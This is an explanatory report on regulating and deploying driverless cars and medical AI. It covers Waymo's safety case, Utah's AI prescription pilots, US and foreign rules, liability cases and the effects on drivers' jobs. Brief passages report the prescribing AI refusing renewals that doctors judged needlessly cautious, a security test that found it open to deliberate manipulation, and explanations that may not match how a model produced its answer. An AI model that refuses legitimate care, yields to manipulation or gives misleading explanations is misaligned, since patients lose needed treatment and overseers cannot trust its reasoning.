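Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known argument against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars on the road when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

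The 10% policy saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions tested, and in the short term under nearly all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports a difference of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Most of the benefit of early release comes later, as a rough calculation shows. The United States had 36,640 road deaths in 2025. At that rate, self-driving cars that were 10% safer and did a fifth of the driving would save about 730 lives a year, while cars that were 90% safer and did all the driving would save about 33,000. If early release brought those better cars forward by five years, it could save about 165,000 people. If it didn't speed up progress, it would save far fewer.

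The argument depends heavily on how much the cars improve by driving among the public. Developers can now learn a lot from simulation and supervised driving, which weakens the argument somewhat. But Waymo's testing evidently didn't catch its school-bus flaw before release, so companies still learn things on public roads that they would otherwise miss.

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which already puts them between RAND's two stricter thresholds. However, RAND's model counted deaths, and Waymo's evidence on deaths is weaker. The argument now matters more for newer companies and for medical AI.

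### Backlash and consent

One objection to early release is that a terrible crash could turn the public against driverless cars and delay the better ones. In the rough calculation, five years of early release would directly save about 3,700 lives. A one-year delay to the better cars would lead to 33,000 deaths, so an 11% chance of causing that delay would cancel the direct benefit.

Cruise's robotaxi business didn't last long after its 2023 crash, but Waymo kept expanding, so one company's disaster doesn't have to stop the industry.

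Another objection is that pedestrians and road workers, unlike passengers, never agreed to be exposed to driverless cars. They never agreed to be exposed to drunk drivers either, so the objection is weak for a pedestrian whose risk falls. It is much stronger for a road worker whose risk rises so that other people can be safer. The company still has a duty to protect that worker, even if its cars save more lives in total.

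### How Waymo decides that its software is ready

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, for example that a car running a new software release can safely carry passengers around Phoenix without a driver. Engineers break this into smaller claims, such as "the car can stop safely after its main computer fails", and attach test results to each. Reviewers can then look for claims with weak evidence and for dangers that no claim covers.

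Waymo's main claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) sets out the company's twelve criteria for approving a software release. One is the collision rate predicted before release. Several concern how the car handles sudden emergencies, behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, follows traffic law and avoids blocking traffic. Others cover cybersecurity and problems that appear on the road. Separate criteria make it harder for a good average crash rate to hide a serious weakness.

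Waymo has compared its software in emergencies with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger. In a 2022 test on some of the fatal Arizona crashes Waymo had reconstructed, the modeled human avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. This is some evidence that the software can outperform a careful driver, not only an average one. But the test covered few crashes, and Waymo built both the model and the simulation.

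A safety case covers only the dangers somebody thought to include. A test plan might check that the car stops for a school bus but not that it stays stopped. Waymo also doesn't publish the pass marks for its criteria, so outsiders can examine its reasoning but can't check whether a particular release passed.

### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been more public about AI prescribing, publishing stages in which doctors gradually do less checking. The state can temporarily exempt companies from some of its rules so they can test an AI. In October 2025 it signed an exemption agreement with Doctronic, whose AI can renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

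Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs and describes how an AI renews prescriptions. Patients first acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI, then prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares this with pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or the case looks complicated, it refers the patient to a doctor.

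Under the original plan, doctors would approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients and review each one afterwards for the next 1,000. They would then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 patients would have meant fewer than two patients per drug. The state later tightened this rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can leave the first phase.

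Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the results from the first five months, when doctors were still approving every renewal. Converted to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

| AI's decision | Doctors' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 43 |
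| Renew | Neither doctor accepted it | 22 |
| Don't renew | The doctor agreed | 193 |
| Don't renew | The doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

At least one doctor therefore accepted 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. This way of counting favors the AI, because a second doctor checked only the cases the first had questioned and might have found mistakes in the other 655 too. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a problem it never asked about. The state has started an independent review.

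Wrong refusals can also do harm, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Doctronic says it can adjust the AI to approve more renewals. That would help some of the 87 patients, but it could also cause more wrong approvals.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. The office didn't yet have strong evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

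An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities when people deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office concluded that safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that the AI still couldn't authorize controlled substances. This is reassuring for honest patients, but a low error rate among them is little evidence that the AI can resist attackers, who search for inputs that make it fail and can reuse or share any trick that works.

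### The doctors' objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, they said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live.

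The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer to fears of immediate harm, but it didn't settle whether the later phases would be safe. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

Other experts disagreed about the risk. Robert Steinbrook of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice" (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, didn't see it as a major concern. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considered the staged reviews a meaningful safeguard (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).

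Critics also wanted the AI to see patients' full medical records. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys are getting worse. The office responded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that clinics often renew prescriptions with little review of recent test results. Pharmacists in most states can also give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

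This is a reasonable defense if the standard is ordinary care, but a weaker one if the standard is a careful doctor. The office admitted that records matter most for long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic treats. It also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. Yet the same memo proposed blood tests, extra appointments or removal for several drugs on the list:

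| Drug | Danger | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Can cause a dangerous heart rhythm | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Serious bleeding | Ask about warning signs before each refill, limit the first to 30 days, and require current lab results and regular doctor visits |
| Prednisone, a steroid | High blood sugar, bone loss and suppressed adrenal glands | Ban automatic renewal of short courses, and require a doctor's visit by day 60 of long-term use |
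| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Disturbed salt levels in the blood | Require a recent blood test and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. Its published summary of changes to the agreement doesn't mention the other safeguards.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI start treatments. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the state had added three pilots that could eventually provide care without human review. In one, which began on October 5, Nolla Health's AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes treatment. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. They then check in every week, and a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working, according to KSL's *Utah pilot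 lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Starting a drug is usually riskier than renewing it, because the AI also has to make the diagnosis and the patient may never have taken the drug. Utah has compensated by allowing only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

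*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. But Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the middle stage would cover roughly another 500 patients. The state describes two physicians approving each prescription at first, and monthly checks of at least 10% in the final stage.

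To leave the first stage, the AI must also agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a rule that should have stopped it. Whether it reaches 95% can depend on how agreement is counted. Doctronic's AI would fail a 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%), but pass if either doctor's approval was enough (97%).

The stages can also be reversed. Nolla must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

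### What 100 prescriptions can show

If doctors check the first 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three explained earlier for fatal crashes.

| Prescriptions with no serious error | Highest rate not excluded | Serious errors per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
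| 250 (one group of Doctronic's drugs) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

This is probably enough evidence to loosen supervision of acne creams. The most likely mistakes would leave someone with irritated skin or pimples that don't clear up. The patient can see the problem and stop using the cream before it does lasting harm. Renewals of hay fever pills and vitamin D are similar. Rarer mistakes could be much worse, such as overlooking a skin cancer, and 500 patients wouldn't be enough to rule them out.

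This evidence isn't nearly enough to let AI renew prescriptions for flecainide or blood thinners on its own. A serious error rate of 0.6% would affect 60 of every 10,000 patients, and some of them could die before a weekly review caught the error. Doctors should keep approving these renewals in advance until they have far more evidence.

The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 100 prescriptions rules out only serious error rates above 6%. The result applies only to the mix of drugs they checked. Doctronic lists cetirizine, a hay fever pill, in the same class as prednisone. If Utah uses those classes as its groups, prednisone could advance after 250 renewals that were mostly for hay fever.

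Later spot checks add evidence slowly. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 10% of them, they will need 25 years to check 30,000. They would learn more from the same number of checks if they reviewed most of the prescriptions for blood thinners and very few of those for vitamins.

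## Who gives permission, and who is liable?

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states license drivers. Medicine has a similar split, with the FDA regulating devices and the states licensing doctors. Software that drives or prescribes doesn't fit this split well, because it is a product that does a licensed person's job.

A robotaxi can carry passengers without passing any federal test of how well it drives, and a chatbot can suggest a diagnosis without counting as a medical device.

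### US rules for driverless cars

NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle doesn't seem to comply.

The standards cover equipment, such as brakes, mirrors and lights, but not driving skill. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA said that whether the software brakes when it should is "an independent question" (quoted by the law firm Covington, 2026).

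Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet federal safety standards the way a family car does, and the company didn't need federal approval for its software. Zoox's robotaxis have neither, so Zoox had to ask for an exemption. Under Part 555, a manufacturer can sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that don't fully comply, according to WardsAuto. NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies.

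Zoox applied in September 2025, and in July 2026 it received a two-year exemption from parts of eight standards. According to its notice, NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which can expand as the technology matures. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems (Carrier Management, 2026). These conditions are the closest thing to a federal driving license for software. But Zoox needs the exemption because its cars lack pedals, not because its software has been shown to be riskier than Waymo's.

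Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no pedals, without asking for an exemption. In September 2026, the week the car began carrying passengers in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit to examine whether Tesla had decided that some standards don't apply to a car with no driver. Tesla had until October 30 to answer, and there was no further news by December 3, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Meanwhile, Tesla launched the Cybercab in Dallas and planned to start in Miami on December 10.

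This dispute may soon matter less. NHTSA has proposed changing six standards to accommodate vehicles without manual controls, and Morrison expects final rules soon. The agency is also working on its first standard for driving performance. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for that standard, and some companies have already taken part in trial tests at intersections. If the equipment rules change first, selling a car without pedals will become easier before there is any federal test of how it drives.

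### State permits and the fight in Congress

States fill part of this gap. In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to open the service to the public. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. Texas began requiring a state authorization in 2026, but companies there mostly vouch for their own vehicles. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge fares, even with its federal exemption, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

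The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would give the federal government more of this power. Manufacturers would have to produce a safety case and report crashes and miles driven to a national database, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The mileage would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. But the bill would also override state laws on driverless vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

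A House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, Brooks (2026) had expressed "grave concerns" about how much authority the bill would give the federal government.

Supporters of federal rules reasonably want one set for the whole country, but overriding the states before a federal driving standard exists would remove the quickest check on a dangerous fleet. California took Waymo off its freeways two days after three of the company's cars drove into a closed section, while a federal standard is probably years away. A safety case, which is a company's argument that its cars are safe, wouldn't replace that check unless somebody outside the company could reject it.

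The case for national rules is stronger for trucks, which routinely cross state lines. In May a House committee voted 62–2 for a transportation bill that includes a framework for driverless trucks and buses. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that manufacturers would need a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. School buses, and trucks carrying hazardous materials, would still need a person on board.

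### Britain, the EU and China

Other governments check more before release:

| | Check before release | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and some states require permits | Depends on state law |
| Britain | The government authorizes the vehicle as self-driving | An authorized company, or a licensed operator for some duties |
| European Union | A national authority approves the vehicle type for the whole EU | Depends on each country's traffic and liability law |
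| China | Ministries and cities approve pilots in stages | Depends partly on local rules |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the clearest answer to who is responsible. Every authorized vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. If a person sits in the driver's seat, the act calls them the *user-in-charge* and protects them from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on. If the car speeds, for example, the company faces the consequences. The user must still insure the car and take over when alerted. A user who ignores the alert loses this protection once the time allowed for taking over runs out.

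The act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information. This offence could cover conduct like Cruise's silence about the woman its car had dragged. British ministers planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services earlier.

In the EU, a manufacturer has to get approval from a national authority before selling a vehicle type. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless systems require the authority to examine the company's safety management and test the vehicle. The rules initially limited sales to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Each country still decides where approved vehicles may run on its roads.

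Chinese cities usually let companies advance from testing with a safety driver to testing without one, and then to charging fares. National ministries decide which cars with higher levels of automation can go on sale. In December 2025 they approved the first two Level 3 models, but only on certain roads and at up to 50 km/h for one and 80 km/h for the other.

National rules for automated driving may become more alike. In June 2026, the US, China, the EU and Britain all supported a United Nations regulation with common requirements and tests for automated driving, Covington reported. The regulation won't bind companies in the US unless NHTSA turns it into a federal rule.

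### When software is a medical device

US law covers any product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention, in the wording that Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. It has to meet four conditions, which the CITI Program, a training provider, summarizes:

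- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a clinician's decision without driving it.
- The clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that reads X-rays or retinal photographs fails the first condition, so it needs the FDA's permission. There are three main routes:

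| Route | Used for | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A device similar to one already on the market | The two are substantially equivalent |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | Its benefits outweigh its risks, given suitable controls |
| Premarket approval | The riskiest devices | It is safe and effective, usually based on clinical trials |

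IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, took the De Novo route in 2018 because nothing like it existed. EyeArt could then apply for 510(k) clearance as a similar device. Most medical AI has taken the 510(k) route, which spares companies from repeating work when two programs do the same job. But small differences can add up if each new device only has to resemble an earlier one.

A company would normally need new permission for any update that could significantly affect safety or accuracy. Since 2022, however, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its mammography software for a new scanner and release the update without asking again, as long as the software still finds at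 least 90% of the cancers in a set of test images. The company would need to apply again to extend the software to a new group of patients, unless the plan covered that change.

### Decision support and general chatbots

On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exemption for decision-support software. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the agency now generally won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, companies had reason to add clinically inappropriate alternatives to avoid giving only one recommendation.

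Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, noted that the FDA commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI. They also considered it unusual that the agency made a change of this size without first asking for public comments.

The exemption depends heavily on the doctor's review. Covington's (2026) guide to the change explains that the law requires that the software isn't meant to be what the doctor mainly relies on. But doctors who can review a recommendation may still miss its mistakes. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled trained doctors who had the whole case in front of them. A language model's written explanation may also differ from how it produced its answer, so a doctor could check the stated reasons carefully and still miss the problem.

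A system like MAI-DxO could perhaps qualify for the exemption if it worked only from text and showed doctors its reasoning. It would probably lose the exemption if it analyzed scans itself. Software that advises patients directly can't qualify, because the exemption covers only tools for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers.

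A general chatbot can avoid all of these rules because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis. Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which the FDA judges largely from the company's claims and the product's design. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that marketing can bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight. But asking a general chatbot about a lump doesn't make it a medical device. The same model could therefore need FDA permission inside an app called "Skin Cancer Checker" but not in a general chatbot.

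Regulating every model that can answer a medical question would be hard, because nearly all of them can, and so can search engines. A narrower rule could apply once a company knows that many people use its product for diagnosis and designs features for them. This rule would depend less on what the company calls the product.

### AI that prescribes

FDA permission wouldn't by itself allow software to practice medicine. State laws generally reserve diagnosis, treatment and prescribing for licensed people, and anyone who does them without a license can face criminal charges. Software can't hold a medical license. If a doctor signs the prescription, the law treats the AI as a tool, however little the doctor did. If nobody signs it, the company needs a change in the law or an exemption like the ones Utah's pilots provide.

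States can also restrict AI's role in care. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care without a licensed professional.

A state can waive only its own rules. Federal drug law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and it isn't settled whether an AI operating under a state exemption meets that requirement. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would close this gap by letting an AI count as a practitioner if the state, which regulates the job, authorized it and the FDA, which regulates the product, had approved or cleared it.

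### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires makers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its answers and stop it. Organizations that use the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

The oversight duty doesn't require a person to approve every result. A clinic could let software clear normal mammograms by itself and still comply, if trained staff monitored the results and could return to full human reading. The duty's weakness is that it mostly concerns what overseers can do, and people who can reject a wrong answer often accept it.

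These duties were due to apply earlier, but an amendment postponed them to two dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

- **December 2, 2027** applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use. These include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and safety systems for managing road traffic.
- **August 2, 2028** applies to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including most medical AI devices.

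Cars are in the August 2028 group, but the oversight duty doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the EU has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. This makes sense, because a duty written for people reading scans would be hard to apply to a car that brakes in a fraction of a second. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way. That would cut duplicate paperwork, but hospitals would lose a direct legal duty that suits medicine much better than driving.

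### Following one crash through the law

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

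McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025, a jury found the company 33% responsible. Its share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish and deter (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. They also blamed how Tesla had promoted the system. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a promotional video of a Tesla on the road, later revealed to be staged, that included the statement "The car is driving itself."

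Tesla is appealing, with support from business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three features weren't standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety systems. The brief warns that braking for objects outside the lane can make a car stop unnecessarily and get hit from behind. It also argues that companies may leave out all safety features if including one exposes them to lawsuits for leaving out others.

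The point about the accelerator is serious, because McGee might have crashed in any car. But under Florida law, it also matters whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Since 2017, General Motors had offered a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on certain divided highways, so at least two of the three features were practical in 2019. It's harder to prove that they would have saved Benavides Leon, because without Autopilot, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road or might have reached for the phone anyway.

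In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict of about $243 million against Tesla, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would reduce the total to about $170 million.

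Suppose a robotaxi had hit the SUV instead. Without a driver like McGee to bear two-thirds of the blame, most of it would fall on the companies. The operator runs the fleet and employs the remote staff, so it would usually be liable for their mistakes. The developer wrote the driving software, and a third company may have built the car. Waymo is both operator and developer, which makes it an obvious company to sue. Contracts usually determine how the companies split the costs afterwards.

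The injured person could argue that the product was defective, but that might require experts to explain why a neural network steered the car as it did. It would be simpler to argue that a careful driver would have stopped. Courts have decided few cases like this, so it isn't clear how readily they will judge software by the standard they apply to drivers. A 2018 British law makes it easier for victims to get compensation by having the self-driving car's insurer pay them first and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

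### Following one missed cancer

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small tumor, but the patient doesn't find out until 18 months later, when it has spread. Who is liable in the United States depends largely on who looked at the image:

| What happened | Who is most likely to be liable |
|---|---|
| The AI and a radiologist both missed the tumor | The radiologist, if a competent one would have seen it, and probably the hospital that employs them |
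| The AI flagged it and the radiologist dismissed the warning | The radiologist, with the warning as evidence |
| The AI cleared the image and nobody else looked | The hospital or the software's maker |
| The patient described symptoms to a general chatbot, which said not to worry | Possibly the chatbot's developer, but the law is least settled here |

A doctor is liable for *malpractice* if their care fell below what a competent colleague would have provided and this harmed the patient. Relying on software that missed a tumor is a weak defense if the tumor was easy to see. A hospital can also be at fault itself, for example if it installed a new scanner and never checked whether the AI still worked with it.

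A case against the software's maker is harder to win. Software with 99% sensitivity is expected to miss 1 in 100 abnormal X-rays, so a single miss doesn't prove it was defective. The patient would need to show that the software performed worse than the maker had claimed, or that a safer design was practical. American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Whoever the patient sues, they have to show that the delay made a difference, which may be impossible if the cancer was already incurable.

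FDA permission can also affect liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval shields a device maker from many claims under state law, but it had ruled in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. Most medical AI is cleared through 510(k) and therefore lacks this protection. Under federal law, complying with federal standards doesn't exempt carmakers from ordinary liability either.

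These rules encourage doctors to be cautious in ways that don't always help patients. A radiologist who could be sued for dismissing an AI warning may order scans for harmless shadows. One who remains liable for everything the AI clears has reason to reread every image, which cancels the time saved. The American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its mistakes and insure against them. This seems right when no doctor sees the case, because the developer is then in the best position to prevent the error.

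### New liability rules in Europe and a US draft

New EU liability rules cover products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claim is likely to be true.

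A manufacturer can be liable for a fault introduced by a software update, or for failing to supply a needed safety update. The developer of a general-purpose model could also be liable if another company built the model into a medical device and a defect in the model caused the harm. The 1% of abnormal X-rays the software is expected to miss would still be difficult cases, because a product can be as safe as people are entitled to expect and still make mistakes.

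The United States has nothing equivalent at the federal level. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers of frontier AI liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would more obviously help a pedestrian hit by a car driven by such a model than a patient who followed a chatbot's advice, since the patient was using the product and no third party was involved. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

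### What each sector could borrow

American regulators of driverless cars act mostly after something goes wrong, through investigations, recalls and suspended permits. Medical regulators do more before release, but they have more trouble detecting harm afterwards. A crash is obvious and companies have to report it, whereas a missed tumor may come to light years later at another hospital, where nobody knows that software cleared the first scan. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but somebody first has to connect the harm to the device.

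Regulators of driverless cars could require something like the FDA's change plans. Under such a plan, Waymo would have had to agree in advance on the tests for the software release that caused its school-bus flaw. The tests would have caught the flaw only if one of them checked that the car stays stopped for a school bus. Regulators could also copy the IDx-DR trial, in which an outside company locked the software so that its maker couldn't adjust it to the test.

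Medicine could use a version of the federal crash-reporting order, with an equivalent of the mileage figures that the order lacks. Makers of autonomous imaging software would report every serious miss they learned of and how many images the software had cleared. Twenty missed cancers would be alarming among 10,000 cleared X-rays and much less so among a million. If the misses clustered at hospitals with one type of scanner, the maker could stop autonomous reporting on that scanner within days, just as Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely.

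## Are drivers and doctors losing their work and their skills?

Robotaxis have taken about a seventh of the ride-hailing market in a few American cities, and human drivers in some places are getting less work. Radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace early, are better paid and in greater demand than ten years ago. There is some evidence, though not conclusive, that doctors who rely on AI become worse at working without it. This matters because hospitals still depend on those doctors when the software fails.

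### How much driving robotaxis do

The world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

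Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April. The research firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis accounted for 15% of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

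If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week, it would take about 4,500 drivers to provide 357,000 rides a week. The number of jobs lost is probably smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or driven themselves.

Many more drivers could eventually be affected. London has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). But Wayve's small trial there still uses human drivers, so job losses in London are only a forecast for now.

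Driverless trucks have replaced even fewer people. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025 and planned to have more than 200 trucks by the end of 2026. If each truck did the work of three drivers, 200 trucks would replace 600 drivers, or about 0.03% of the 2.2 million Americans who drive heavy trucks.

### What has happened to drivers' pay

In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in five metropolitan areas with robotaxis completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, according to Quartz, which used data from a company that tracks drivers' earnings. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* reports that trips per hour fell nearly 10% in Los Angeles and 2.6% nationwide. About half of the decline in the robotaxi cities matched the nationwide decline.

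Gridwise's newer analysis, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. Drivers in San Francisco earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024. The median fee that platforms such as Uber and Lyft kept from each trip there fell from $3.10 to $1.64, while the median price for riders stayed at $16.95. In Los Angeles, the platforms' percentage fee barely fell. Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers there have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

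Robotaxis have about the same share of spending in both cities, so market share alone can't explain the difference. The platforms may have given up more of each fare in San Francisco to keep drivers from leaving. But Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market.

Drivers' average pay can also rise while their total work falls. Suppose 1,000 drivers share 80,000 trips a week, or 80 each. If robotaxis take 15% of the trips and 200 drivers quit, the remaining 800 share 68,000 trips, or 85 each, so their average pay rises.

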